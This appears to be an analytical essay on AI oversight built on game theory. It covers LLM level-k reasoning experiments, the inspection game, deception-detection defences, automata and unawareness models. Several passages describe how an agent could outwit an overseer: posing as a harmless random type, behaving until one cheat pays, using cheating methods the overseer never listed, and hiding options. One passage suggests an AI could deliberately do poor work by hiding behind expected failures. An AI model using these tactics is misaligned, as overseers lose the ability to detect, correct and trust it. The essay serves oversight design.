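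Models may answer all such tests from memory, because descriptions of the standard games and their solutions are probably in their training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026) therefore uses four new games in which the published answers don't work and each level calls for a different move. In its version of the 11–20 game, players choose a number from 50 to 70, and the main bonus goes to a player who undercuts the other by exactly 2, so the moves for successive levels are 70, 68, 66 and so on. In a version with five players in a ring, the correct moves go down and then jump back up (20, 17, 14, 11, 18), so a model can't succeed by subtracting the same amount every time.

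Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned, so it had to work out the opponent's move and respond. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma chose the correct move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet was right in only 41% to 54% of trials, but it was within one level of the answer in at least 91%. When it had to reason more than four steps, it consistently stopped one step short. Each best response in its written reasoning was correct, but it worked out the wrong number of them.

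These models can therefore follow a chain of ten best responses fairly reliably, several times as many as people usually follow unprompted. But Zhang and Sarkar did not give people the same task. A person who knows that her opponent is at level 8 could also subtract 2 nine times, so the result doesn't show that the models can reason further than people.

### Choosing the right depth

To win these games, a player must judge how many steps ahead the others will reason, as well as reason ahead. Against the students in Tel Aviv, a player who requested 17 would have earned 23 shekels on average. Requesting 15, two steps deeper, would have earned only 16.2, because almost nobody requested 16. The equilibrium strategy would have earned 20.3. The best request was one step deeper than a request that enough of the students had made.

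Early chess programs chose their moves assuming that the opponent would always find the best reply. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes how researchers later realized that real opponents have limits, and that a program that accounts for those limits can do better than one that assumes perfect play.

Zhang and Sarkar tested this kind of judgment in a second condition. They did not tell the models the opponent's level but let them look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained some random noise. The table gives the range across the four models when the noise was lowest.

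| Game | Correct when told the opponent's level | Correct when shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring version | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction (every bidder pays, only the highest wins) | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game (two players claim shares of a fixed sum) | 49–88% | 1–3% |

In the auction, most wrong answers were off by one level, but in the Nash demand game hardly any were that close. Some errors came from reasoning too far. When the opponent did not think strategically at all, the models usually recognized this but still went several steps past the right move. Each model was right more often when its written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected it to do. Sonnet was right 40% of the time when it reasoned this way and 19% when it did not, though it did so in only 6% of trials.

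In *Not Yet* (May 2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues report that people beat AI models in a tournament of the Colonel Blotto game. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. An even split gives each state about 11 trips. A player who expects even splits can give up one state and put slightly more into the other eight, and a player who expects that can give up a second state. The researchers count each state a player gives up as one more level of reasoning.

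In the final tournament, 207 entries from people and 207 from AI models all played one another, and people took the top ten places. More than a quarter of the AI entries were at the lowest level, compared with 7% of the human ones. Strategies that concentrated on five states (level 4) did clearly better than an even split, but those at levels 1 to 3 did not, and those beyond level 4 had no reliable advantage.

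Based on the scores that Dagaev and colleagues list in *Not Yet: Humans Outperform LLMs in a Colonel Blotto Tournament*, the average person scored about 238 points out of a possible 413 and the average AI entry about 175. The AI entries came from 26 models, some of them very small. The strongest models of 2025 were already ahead of the average person, though behind the best participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 about 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 about 268.

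The people in the tournament hardly adapted to their opponents either. They could submit different strategies for the tournament among people only and the two that included AI models, but most changed little. All entries were due at the same time, so people could not learn from earlier results, and many may have had no idea how an AI model would play. Their good results seem to have come more from rules of thumb that suited the game than from insight into their opponents.

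Alekseenko and colleagues, cited by Dagaev and colleagues, found a weakness in how the models play the guessing game. The models played closer to equilibrium than people did, but they failed to take advantage of the two-player version, where a guess of 0 can't lose because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number.

### From the laboratory to oversight

These games leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The players know every possible move and can find a best response with a line of arithmetic. A real overseer may be unable to calculate the agent's best response, or may not have thought of one of its options, and estimates of reasoning depth don't measure either problem. The estimates also don't establish how many steps ahead an overseer can reason, because the students worked alone for a few minutes, while a team designing an audit policy can take weeks, write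 out the chain of responses and have AI models check it.

An overseer may also learn very little from an agent's record about how deeply the agent reasons. In the inspection game, the chain of best responses returns to its start after four steps. So if a level-0 agent complies, a level-4 agent does too, and an overseer can't tell them apart by their behavior. Zhang and Sarkar built their games to rule out such coincidences, but overseers usually can't choose an agent's tasks so that each depth of reasoning leads to different behavior.

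AI agents may find it easier to judge how far people reason than people find it to judge agents. Decades of published experiments describe how far people typically reason, and Zhang and Sarkar think it reasonable to assume that models have these results in their training data. An overseer has no such record for a new model. The 2026 tests cover few models, none of them among the strongest available by the end of that year, and a model that does well in one game may fail in another. An agent may be able to exploit an overseer who underestimates how far it reasons, while an overseer who overestimates this may take precautions against moves the agent would never have considered.

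## What happens when the agent reasons more steps ahead than the overseer?

People usually take one or two steps of reasoning in an unfamiliar game, while some AI models can follow ten when they know how deeply their opponent reasons. An overseer who stops reasoning too early can lose much more than the small prize a player would miss in a guessing game. In the inspection game, her losses don't shrink steadily as she reasons further.

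### The inspection game, level by level

In the inspection game, the overseer loses 1 if she audits and 10 if she misses a cheat, while the agent gains 2 from undetected cheating and loses 8 if she catches it. Suppose a level-0 overseer audits half the time and a level-0 agent cheats half the time, both at random. A level-1 overseer expects a random agent and would lose 5 on average by not auditing, so she audits. A level-1 agent expects a random overseer and would lose 3 on average by cheating, so it complies. A level-2 overseer expects this compliance and skips the audit. A level-3 agent expects her to skip it, so it cheats.

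Here is what happens to overseers who each face an agent exactly one level above their own:

| Overseer's level | What she expects from the agent | Her choice | What the agent does | Payoff she expects | Payoff she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheats half the time | audit | complies (level 2) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | complies | do not audit | cheats (level 3) | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | complies | do not audit | cheats (level 4) | 0 | −10 |
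| 4 | cheats | audit | complies (level 5) | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | cheats | audit | complies (level 6) | −1 | −1 |

The level-1 overseer loses 1, for an audit she turns out not to need. The level-2 overseer reasons one step further and loses 10. The pattern repeats every four levels, so an overseer who is equally likely to stop anywhere in the cycle loses 5.5 on average. She also can't tell whether one more step would help her, because that depends on where she is in the cycle. If she ignored the agent's reasoning and always audited, she would lose only 1.

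An agent gains little from reasoning more than one step further than the overseer, provided it knows how far she reasons. A level-5 agent would comply when facing a level-2 overseer, because it expects her to be at level 4 and to audit. But an agent that can take five steps and knows that she takes only two will act as a level-3 agent does, and cheat. It then earns 2, the highest payoff in this game, so being able to take more steps would not help it against her. Extra depth is useful mainly in case the overseer reasons further than the agent thought.

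The overseer would be safer if she allowed for the whole range of simpler agents, as players in the cognitive hierarchy model do. With an average of 1.5 steps, about 22% of agents choose at random, and half of those cheat. These random agents alone put the chance of cheating at 11%, just above the 10% needed to justify an audit. So every overseer who takes at least one step keeps auditing and loses only 1. But if the average rises above about 1.6 steps, random agents become too rare to justify an audit, and overseers who reason far enough stop auditing again.

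If the overseer commits to a 21% audit rate, she doesn't need to reason further ahead than the agent. Every agent from level 1 upward complies, and she loses 0.21 on average whether the agent reasons one step ahead or a hundred. This holds only if she understands the game correctly and the agent responds to the audit rate. Against a level-0 agent that cheats half the time regardless, a 21% rate loses her 4.16 on average, and she would do better to audit everything.

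### Why she cannot model the deeper agent

A level-3 agent chooses its action based on what it expects a level-2 overseer to do. To predict that choice, a level-2 overseer would need a model of the agent that contains a model of herself, which would contain her model of the agent, and so on without end. The level-*k* model avoids this regress only because every player in it expects an opponent who reasons fewer steps ahead, so the overseer cannot model an agent who reasons as far ahead as she does.

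*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) argues that all models of this kind have a logical limit. A player with a shallower model cannot in general correctly infer the intentions of a player with a deeper one, and the paper concludes that this leaves the shallower player open to manipulation.

The limit applies to an overseer who stays at a fixed level of reasoning, but a real one might not. When the agent surprises her, she can reason one step further. The agent can do the same, though, and Alon and colleagues warn that this could become a resource-intensive arms race. How long it would be worth continuing probably depends on the setting. They cite Harmen de Weerd and colleagues, who argued in a 2022 paper that reasoning about others' reasoning is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations.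 The inspection game, with only two options on each side, is very different from such negotiations.

The overseer could also abandon the hierarchy of reasoning levels and look for an equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In the inspection game without commitment, she would then audit 20% of the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between cheating and complying. If the agent cheats every time, she loses an average of 8.2 per round. She gets the equilibrium payoff only if the agent also plays its equilibrium strategy.

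### A sender that poses as random

To see what a deeper reasoner can do with its advantage, Alon and colleagues simulated an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither of them gets anything. All the players were computer programs. Alon and colleagues count depth from −1, so their numbers are one lower than the levels used here:

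| Level here | Their number | Player | How it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | simple sender | makes offers without modeling the receiver |
| 1 | 0 | receiver | works out which simple sender she faces, and responds |
| 2 | 1 | deceptive sender | simulates the receiver and shapes what she believes |

The simple senders come in three types. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep more than 0.1 and 0.5 of each unit, respectively. They open with offers close to 0 and raise them when the receiver refuses, until they reach their limit.

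The receiver knows these three types from the start, and after every offer she updates her beliefs about which one she faces. If the sender seems to have a minimum, she refuses low offers to push it upward. If the sender seems to be random, her best policy is to accept every offer, because refusing doesn't affect the next one.

The level-2 sender exploits this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple sender with a minimum would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that she is dealing with a random sender. It then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't change her mind, because a random sender is as likely to make eleven offers of 0.1 in a row as any other particular sequence of eleven.

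The receiver held her false belief for all 12 rounds. The sender, which needed only one more level of reasoning than she had, kept on average 40% to 70% more than she expected, depending on its minimum.

These percentages come from one small game with three built-in types and shouldn't be expected elsewhere, but the method of deception seems more general. The receiver's list included a harmless type that she could do nothing about, and the sender only had to look like it. An AI agent that wanted to do poor work on some tasks could try something similar if its overseer already expects some random failures and has learned that complaining about them doesn't help.

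### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can't work out what the level-2 sender is doing, but she can notice that her results don't match what she expects. A random sender offers half a unit on average, but after several rounds she has received far less than that. Alon and colleagues base their remedy on such mismatches. In every round, their receiver runs two checks for each type of sender she knows.

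- *Does the behavior look typical?* For a random sender, she compares how often each offer has occurred with how often it should occur. For a sender whose offers depend on earlier rounds, she simulates many sequences and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A sequence with many repeats compresses unusually well, so she can tell that it is too regular for the type in question.
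- *Are the rewards about right?* She simulates what she would have earned against each type and checks whether her actual total falls within the normal range.

If a type fails either check, she rules it out for the rest of the game. Once she has ruled out every type, she concludes that the sender is outside her model, stops trying to predict them, and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a "grim trigger", where she refuses every further offer even though this leaves them both with nothing.

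The refusals are meant as a threat. Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows exactly how the checks work and can predict when they will trigger refusals, so it must pass them to keep earning. In the simulation, the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver's total come closer to what a random sender would have given. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

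The receiver may earn less even when the ratio is fairer, as Alon and colleagues acknowledge. Against the sender with the lower minimum, some settings left the receiver's income roughly the same as with no checks, while others cut it by more than half. The sender with the higher minimum refused to cooperate under most settings, because cooperating would have meant making offers that were bad for it. No single choice of settings was best against both senders.

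The remedy hurts the receiver most when the sender really is random. A short random sequence often looks irregular in some way, so strict checks raise a false alarm. The receiver then refuses everything and gives up about half a unit per round, with no benefit, because a random sender doesn't react to refusals. To earn much from random senders, she has to keep the checks loose, which also gives a deceptive sender more room to deceive her.

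Alon and colleagues list other causes of false alarms, such as a wrong estimate of how common each type is or an honest partner's mistake. The checks can also wrongly flag partners who are simpler than the receiver assumes, even though she could have understood them.

### What the defensive policy costs

How much an overseer should worry about false alarms depends on what she does after one. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Alon and colleagues have the player fall back on the choice with the best worst case. They test this in a game with two possible payoff tables. The numbers show what the column player pays the row player:

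| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player may know which game it is in, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees its payoffs until the end. At each stage, the player who reasons more deeply takes advantage of the other. A level-0 row player who knows that this is game 1 plays top, which has the higher average payoff. A level-1 column player sees this, infers game 1 and plays middle, so it loses nothing. A level-2 row player in game 1 can therefore play bottom, so that the column player infers game 2, plays left and loses 4. A level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and plays right, so the row player loses 2.

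When the level-2 row player also runs the check on behavior, it notices that the column player's choices don't match any opponent it knows. It switches to top, which guarantees it a payoff of at least 0 in game 1. The column player's best response is then middle, and both get 0. The row player no longer loses anything, even though it still doesn't understand how it was being outwitted.

An overseer in the inspection game is in a similar position, because she loses little by falling back on auditing. Suppose a level-2 overseer plays 12 rounds against an agent one level above her and discovers any harm at the end of each round. She expects compliance every time, so her model can't explain even a single cheat. If she carries on as before, she loses 120 over the 12 rounds. If she audits every remaining round after the first cheat, she loses 10 once and then 1 in each of 11 rounds, or 21 in total.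 If the first-round alarm were false, she would lose at most 11 by responding this way. She would still have done better to audit from the start, for a loss of 12, or to commit to the 21% rate, for a loss of about 2.5.

The alarm limits her losses only if she survives the first cheat and finds out about it. An agent that understands the alarm can behave exactly as she expects until one cheat is worth more to it than everything it would gain by continuing to behave. Alon and colleagues raise a version of this problem. A deeper reasoner might be more generous than expected and then betray its partner at the end, so they say the defense should also guard against this, but their simulations don't test it.

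### When the simpler player has the upper hand

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) shows that the weaker reasoner can sometimes have the advantage, unlike in the cases so far. It studies a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning ability and one who can use only a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever automaton it faces, and that the weaker player can sometimes use this to "blackmail" it.

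The Prisoner's Dilemma provides an example. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 4, and the other gets 0. Suppose that the overseer uses this automaton, starting in state 1:

| State | Overseer's move | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | go to state 2 | stay in state 1 |
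| 2 | cooperate | go to state 1 | go to state 3 |
| 3 | defect | go to state 1 | stay in state 3 |

An agent that always cooperates alternates between payoffs of 0 and 3, averaging 1.5 per round. If it always defects, it gets 1 per round. It could also cooperate in state 1, defect in state 2 for a payoff of 4, and cooperate in state 3 to return to state 1, but this earns 4 every three rounds, or 1.33 per round. Its best response is therefore to always cooperate, even though the overseer defects every other round. She alternates between 4 and 3, averaging 3.5, which is more than she would get if both always cooperated.

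She can rely on this outcome because the agent is capable enough to learn how her automaton works by trying out moves, and it will then choose the best response. An agent that couldn't work this out might defect forever, and both would keep getting 1.

Gilboa and Samet need the automaton to be connected, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that without this condition, the automaton may be "vengeful" and punish the agent forever for one early move. The agent could then ruin its prospects just by exploring, and no strategy would be best against every automaton. The grim trigger is vengeful in this sense, so an overseer who uses one should announce it.

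Even an agent with unlimited reasoning ability may need a very long time to learn a rule that its opponent hasn't announced. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has played one particular sequence of moves, then starts to cooperate. With 31 states, there are about a billion possible sequences, and an agent may have to try most of them. They also show that if the weaker player can use any reasonably fast program instead of an automaton, it has a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma against which every program falls at least 1 point per round short of the best possible result.

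In the inspection game, the overseer could use a rule of this kind without any randomness. Suppose she never audits as long as the agent behaves, lets it cheat freely in every hundredth round, and responds to a cheat in any other round with 200 rounds of audits. An agent that cares about its long-run average does best to wait for the free cheat, which gains it 2 per 100 rounds. If it cheats right away, it gets 2 and then nothing for 200 rounds. The overseer loses 10 per 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, which is about half of what she loses with the 21% audit rate. Extra reasoning doesn't help the agent do better. But the rule works only if she discovers every cheat and can tolerate the ones she allows.

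### How much smarter is smart enough?

To blackmail the agent, the overseer must be able to offer something it wants. In a zero-sum game she has nothing to offer, and Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can hold her long-run payoff down to her security level. In matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The overseer could guarantee an average of 0 by flipping a fair coin. But if she is a finite automaton without a coin, she must eventually repeat herself, and an unlimited opponent that has learned the pattern wins every round.

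In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) has both players use automata and measures complexity by the number of states. The players may choose their automata at random, but the automata themselves don't randomize. He proves that in a zero-sum game, when both automata are large, the larger one brings almost no lasting advantage if its size is only a polynomial function of the smaller one's, such as its square or cube. To gain such an advantage, the larger player needs strategies that are "much more complicated" (1991 working paper of the same title).

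Neyman's proof in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows how a player can defend against an opponent with more states. She draws a random sequence of moves, as long as her number of states allows, and repeats it indefinitely. In matching pennies, a player with *k* states can draw any of 2^*k* sequences. The opponent's automaton makes a particular series of guesses from each starting state, and that series does well against only a tiny fraction of the sequences. To do well against most of them, the automaton needs a number of states that grows exponentially with *k*.

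Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find how many states the opponent needs to predict almost every move. In matching pennies, the number is close to 2^*k*. The change around that number is gradual, so an automaton with slightly fewer states still wins most of the time. When they wrote, it was an open problem what happens with far fewer states, but still exponentially many in *k*.

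These results are about very large automata, so they don't give exact figures for small ones. As a rough guide, an overseer with 20 states would be safe until her opponent had about a million, and an overseer with 100 states would be safe until her opponent had about 10^30.

A gap between an overseer and an AI agent that looks enormous when counted in states shouldn't reassure the overseer, because the agent may need very little memory to overcome it. A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in 2^*b* different states, so 10^30 states correspond to only about 100 bits. If an overseer repeats a random schedule of audits every 100 days, the agent can record in 100 bits which days she audited during the first cycle and then know the whole schedule. She would do better to draw new random numbers every day, because no amount of memory helps an agent predict those.

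### A rule that she keeps

All of these results concern an overseer who follows a simple rule, but they assume that she chose the rule well. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and his theorems cover only the former. His limited players can consider every strategy up to a certain size. He suggests they could be interpreted as having unlimited abilities but using limited devices to carry out their strategies. An overseer who reasons less well than her agent has the opposite problem, since she may have excellent devices and still give them the wrong rule.

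She also has to stick to the rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the agent could defect in every round. It would then get 0.5 less per round than with its best response, but she would get 2.5 less, falling from 3.5 to 1. If she gives in and offers ordinary cooperation, the agent gets 3 per round instead of 1.5, so each such round makes up for three rounds of holding out. An agent that expects her to give in therefore has a good reason to resist, even though its best response to an automaton that always follows the rule is to cooperate.

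The overseer can protect herself by having a machine carry out the rule, so that she cannot change it in response to what the agent does or tells her. The rule can include the alarm that Alon and colleagues propose, as long as she decides in advance what will trigger it and what will follow. The agent then gains nothing by arguing with her, but she also cannot correct the rule if she has misunderstood the game. If the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma had a third option that gave it 2 per round whatever she did, it would take that option instead of the 1.5 it gets by cooperating, and her automaton could not induce it to cooperate.

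## What happens when the overseer cannot list the agent's possible actions?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single extra option made the overseer's rule useless. Something similar can happen in the inspection game, and she could not prevent it by reasoning more steps ahead.

### An unlisted way to cheat

Suppose the overseer has committed to the 21% audit rate and expects to lose 0.21, because she knows of only one way to cheat, which audits always catch. But the agent also knows a second way, which audits catch only half the time. As before, the agent gets 2 if it gets away with cheating and −8 if she catches it, and she gets −10 if she misses it.

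If the overseer audits at a rate of *a*, she catches this kind of cheating with probability *a*/2. The agent's expected payoff from cheating is then 2(1 − *a*/2) − 8(*a*/2), or 2 − 5*a*. At a 21% audit rate, this is 0.95, so the agent cheats every time. The overseer loses about 9.2 on average, with 0.21 from auditing and the rest from losing 10 in the 89.5% of cases she misses. To deter the agent, she would have to audit more than 40% of the time.

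The rate she needs depends on how often an audit catches the cheating:

| Share of cheats an audit catches | Audit rate above which the agent complies | Agent's gain from cheating at a 21% rate | Overseer's payoff at a 21% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 40% | +0.95 | −9.16 |
| 25% | 80% | +1.48 | −9.69 |
| 10% | none | +1.79 | −10.00 |
| 0% | none | +2.00 | −10.21 |

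No audit rate deters a method that audits catch less than 20% of the time. If audits catch a method half the time and the overseer knows about it, she can deter it by auditing at 41% instead of 21%, which lowers her payoff by only 0.20. Nearly all of her loss from such a method therefore comes from not knowing about it.

Always auditing would also make the agent comply if it responds to the threat, and the overseer would then lose 1. If the agent used the second method anyway, she would lose 6 on average, so her true security level is −6.

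### Each player's version of the game

In 1972 the economist George Shackle complained that game theory leaves no room for surprise, because it assumes the players know every possible move. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes the complaint and argues that newer models can address it.

These models give each player a personal version of the game. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) represents a situation as a set of games, one for the modeler and one for each version that some player might take to be the real one. The inspection game needs two. In the full version, the agent can comply, cheat in the ordinary way or cheat in the way that audits often miss. The overseer's version lacks the last option. The agent knows both versions and knows that the overseer is working from the smaller one. The overseer can't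 picture the agent's view of the game, because it contains an action she has never thought of.

Halpern and Rêgo also adapt the idea of equilibrium. Each player has a strategy for every version of the game they might believe in, and each strategy must be a best response within that version. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. In the inspection game with commitment, the overseer audits 21% of the time, which is right in her version, where the agent complies. The real agent plays the full version and cheats, so she loses 9.2 even though neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning.

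Economists have developed several models of this kind with different notation. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) notes that they are all consistent with the same notion of awareness, so the choice between them matters little here.

Unawareness can also make an overseer too cautious. In Halpern and Rêgo's first example, player A can end the game at once or let player B move. B has an option that would make it worthwhile for A to continue, but A doesn't know about it. The only continuation A knows about gives A 0, while ending the game gives A 1, so A ends the game. An overseer might similarly refuse to delegate a task because she doesn't know about the best way for the agent to do it.

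### What happens after a surprise

A player's awareness can grow during play. Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds possibilities she had not conceived of. In his first example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. The agent has three possible actions, but she is aware of only two, and delegating looks better than doing the job herself whichever of those two it takes. The third action gives the agent a payoff of 10 and leaves her with nothing. She delegates, the agent takes the third action, and she discovers that it exists, so the next time she does the job herself.

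Every earlier theory of unawareness that Schipper considers predicts the first round correctly. He objects to calling the result an equilibrium, because an equilibrium should be behavior that can continue, and this behavior ends after happening once. He calls such a game "self-destroying". He proves that if the players keep playing rationally, they can always reach a game in which nobody discovers anything new, though they may still understand that game differently. An overseer could remain unaware of some of the agent's options indefinitely because nothing she sees contradicts her understanding of the game.

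In the inspection game, the overseer would limit the damage by discovering the harm and how it happened. She would lose about 10 once and then audit with a probability of 41%. But Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round, so the agent uses its secret action as soon as it benefits from doing so. An agent that cared about later rounds could save the action for the task where it would gain the most.

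The overseer also has to decide how likely the newly discovered action is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, doesn't help because it redistributes probability when she rules possibilities out, and she has just added one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when new possibilities appear, the old ones lose probability in proportion to what they had, so the ratios between them stay the same.

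Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent will comply and a 10% chance that it will cheat in the ordinary way. She then discovers a second way to cheat and gives it a probability of 20%. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of compliance to ordinary cheating at nine to one, so their probabilities fall to 72% and 8%.

Karni and Vierø apply the rule to several kinds of discovery. Columbus found a continent that could not have been on his list of possible outcomes, and physicists found a new way to produce energy and explosions. In other cases, people know about an action and a result but think the action cannot lead to the result. French doctors in Panama put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. Similarly, an overseer who believes that an audit always stops the harm knows about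 both audits and harm but gives no probability to harm occurring despite an audit.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, as Karni and Vierø acknowledge. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't give the overseer the new possibility's probability, which is the number she most needs.

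The rule also looks doubtful when an opponent chooses among the possibilities. An agent that would have cheated in the ordinary way has good reason to switch to a method that audits catch half as often. The overseer should therefore take most of the new method's probability from ordinary cheating and little from compliance, which changes the ratio between them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed the theory so that a discovery can also rule out something that previously seemed possible.

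### When the agent chooses what to reveal

In the cases so far, the overseer learns about an option only when it harms her. An agent could also tell her about some of its options beforehand. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) shows that an agent can gain by revealing extreme options and hiding moderate ones. This result is less obvious than the earlier ones, which counts somewhat against Carlier and Davidson's doubt that models of unawareness could teach us much.

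One application is a purchasing manager who buys equipment for a company and knows the market better than the company does. The manager first tells the company about some of the products. The company then lists the products it will allow. After that, the manager finds out what the job requires and buys something from the list.

Suppose the job needs a machine with a power between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The overseer wants the machine's power to match what the job needs, while the agent always wants 0.2 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the machine's power and the power that side wanted.

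If the overseer knows every machine on the market, she permits any machine up to 0.8. The agent then buys what it wants until the need reaches 0.6, and buys 0.8 whenever the need is higher. Needs between 0.6 and 1 average 0.8, so the cap is right on average over that range. The overseer's expected loss is 0.0293 and the agent's is 0.0213.

Now suppose she knows of no machine between 0.7 and 0.9, and the agent doesn't mention any. She can no longer set the cap at 0.8, so she must either stop at 0.7 or also permit 0.9. If she permits 0.9, the agent will buy it instead of 0.7 whenever the need exceeds 0.6. In those cases she wants 0.8 on average, so 0.7 and 0.9 are equally good for her. She is willing to permit 0.9, and the agent could break the tie by revealing a machine at 0.89, which she would strictly prefer to a cap of 0.7. Compared with the cap at 0.8, permitting 0.9 raises her expected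 loss to 0.0317 and cuts the agent's by more than half, to 0.0097.

The agent loses a little from this, because it has to settle for 0.7 when it would have liked a machine between 0.7 and 0.8. But it gets a more powerful machine whenever the need is high, which is when the cap used to hurt it most.

How much the agent can gain depends on which machines the overseer already knows:

| Known machine closest to 0.8 | What the agent hides | Most powerful machine she permits | Overseer's loss | Agent's loss |
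|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | nothing | 0.80 | 0.0293 | 0.0213 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.0299 | 0.0144 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0317 | 0.0097 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.0363 | 0.0073 |

In the last row, the agent could hide more but doesn't, because it would lose too much flexibility. Auster and Pavoni prove that the gap the agent would like to create grows with its bias. They also prove that when a simple cap is the overseer's best policy under full awareness, the agent reveals everything if and only if the overseer already knows the option at the cap. If she knows about the machine at 0.8, she therefore gains nothing by learning about the others herself, because the agent will tell her about them.

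The losses in this example are small because the agent's aims are close to hers and she knows exactly how they differ. Auster and Pavoni also assume that she fully understands each option the agent reveals. An AI agent with greater expertise might reveal an option but leave her with a false idea of its consequences, in which case knowing that the option exists would protect her much less.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

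An overseer who knows every possible action can write her rules in two equivalent ways. She can list what she permits and forbid everything else, or list what she forbids and permit everything else. If she is unaware of some actions, the first approach forbids them and the second permits them.

Suppose she knows only the machines up to 0.7. If she writes a forbidden list, she forbids nothing, since she would permit machines up to 0.8. The agent has no reason to tell her about any others, because anything she doesn't know about is already allowed. It always buys the machine it wants, and her loss is 0.04. With a permitted list, the agent has to reveal a more powerful machine before it can buy one. It reveals those from 0.9 upward and she permits 0.9, so her loss is 0.0317.

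The difference could be far larger with other actions. In the machine example, even the agent's favorite choice is only 0.2 away from what the overseer wants. If the agent also had an unknown action that would reduce her payoff by 10, a forbidden list would allow it and a permitted list would not. Penalties for specified offenses work like a forbidden list, so the overseer in the inspection game has no protection against methods she hasn't thought of.

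With a permitted list, the overseer loses the benefit of any good option she can't name, and something has to stop the agent from acting outside the list. The list also protects her only as far as its entries are specific. An entry such as "edit the code" permits every edit the agent can think of, including ones she would have forbidden if she had thought of them.

She might do better by describing actions indirectly. In the machine example, she could permit any machine with a power of up to 0.8, whether or not she has heard of it. Auster and Pavoni make a similar comparison with an overseer who can describe every possible action but is unsure which ones are available. That overseer permits a range without gaps, whatever the agent reveals. The agent then can't gain by leaving a gap in her list, although it may still be able to influence where she sets the upper limit.

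This suggests that limits on measurable quantities, such as spending or computing time, can cover actions that nobody has listed. These limits work well only if the quantity captures what the overseer cares about. Auster and Pavoni warn that describing permitted actions indirectly could also allow one that harms her in a way she hasn't thought of, so she may prefer to permit specific actions.

### Letting the agent propose additions

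An overseer who gives the agent a list of permitted actions can add a clause that lets the agent ask for approval of new actions later. Auster and Pavoni use the term "introspective" for a principal who thinks of adding this clause. She doesn't have to describe the unknown actions in advance, and the agent can't take one without her consent.

In their model, the agent makes its proposal after it learns what the job requires. Suppose the list permits every machine up to 0.7, plus the one at 0.9, and the need turns out to be 0.52. The agent proposes a machine at 0.72. An overseer who knew the whole market would realize that the agent had asked for its favorite, work out that the need was 0.52, and refuse. But this overseer has only just heard of the machine at 0.72 and can't think of the others the agent might have proposed. She can infer only that the agent prefers 0.72 to both 0.7 and 0.9,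 which would be true for any need between 0.51 and 0.61. If she refuses, there is about a 10% chance that the agent will buy the machine at 0.9, so she accepts.

She would have done slightly better to refuse this time, because the agent would then have bought 0.7. But she gains on average, because the agent no longer buys 0.9 when a smaller amount would satisfy it. The clause lowers her expected loss from 0.0317 to 0.0310 and the agent's from 0.0097 to 0.0090. These figures assume that she accepts as many proposals as she reasonably can, which is the equilibrium Auster and Pavoni focus on.

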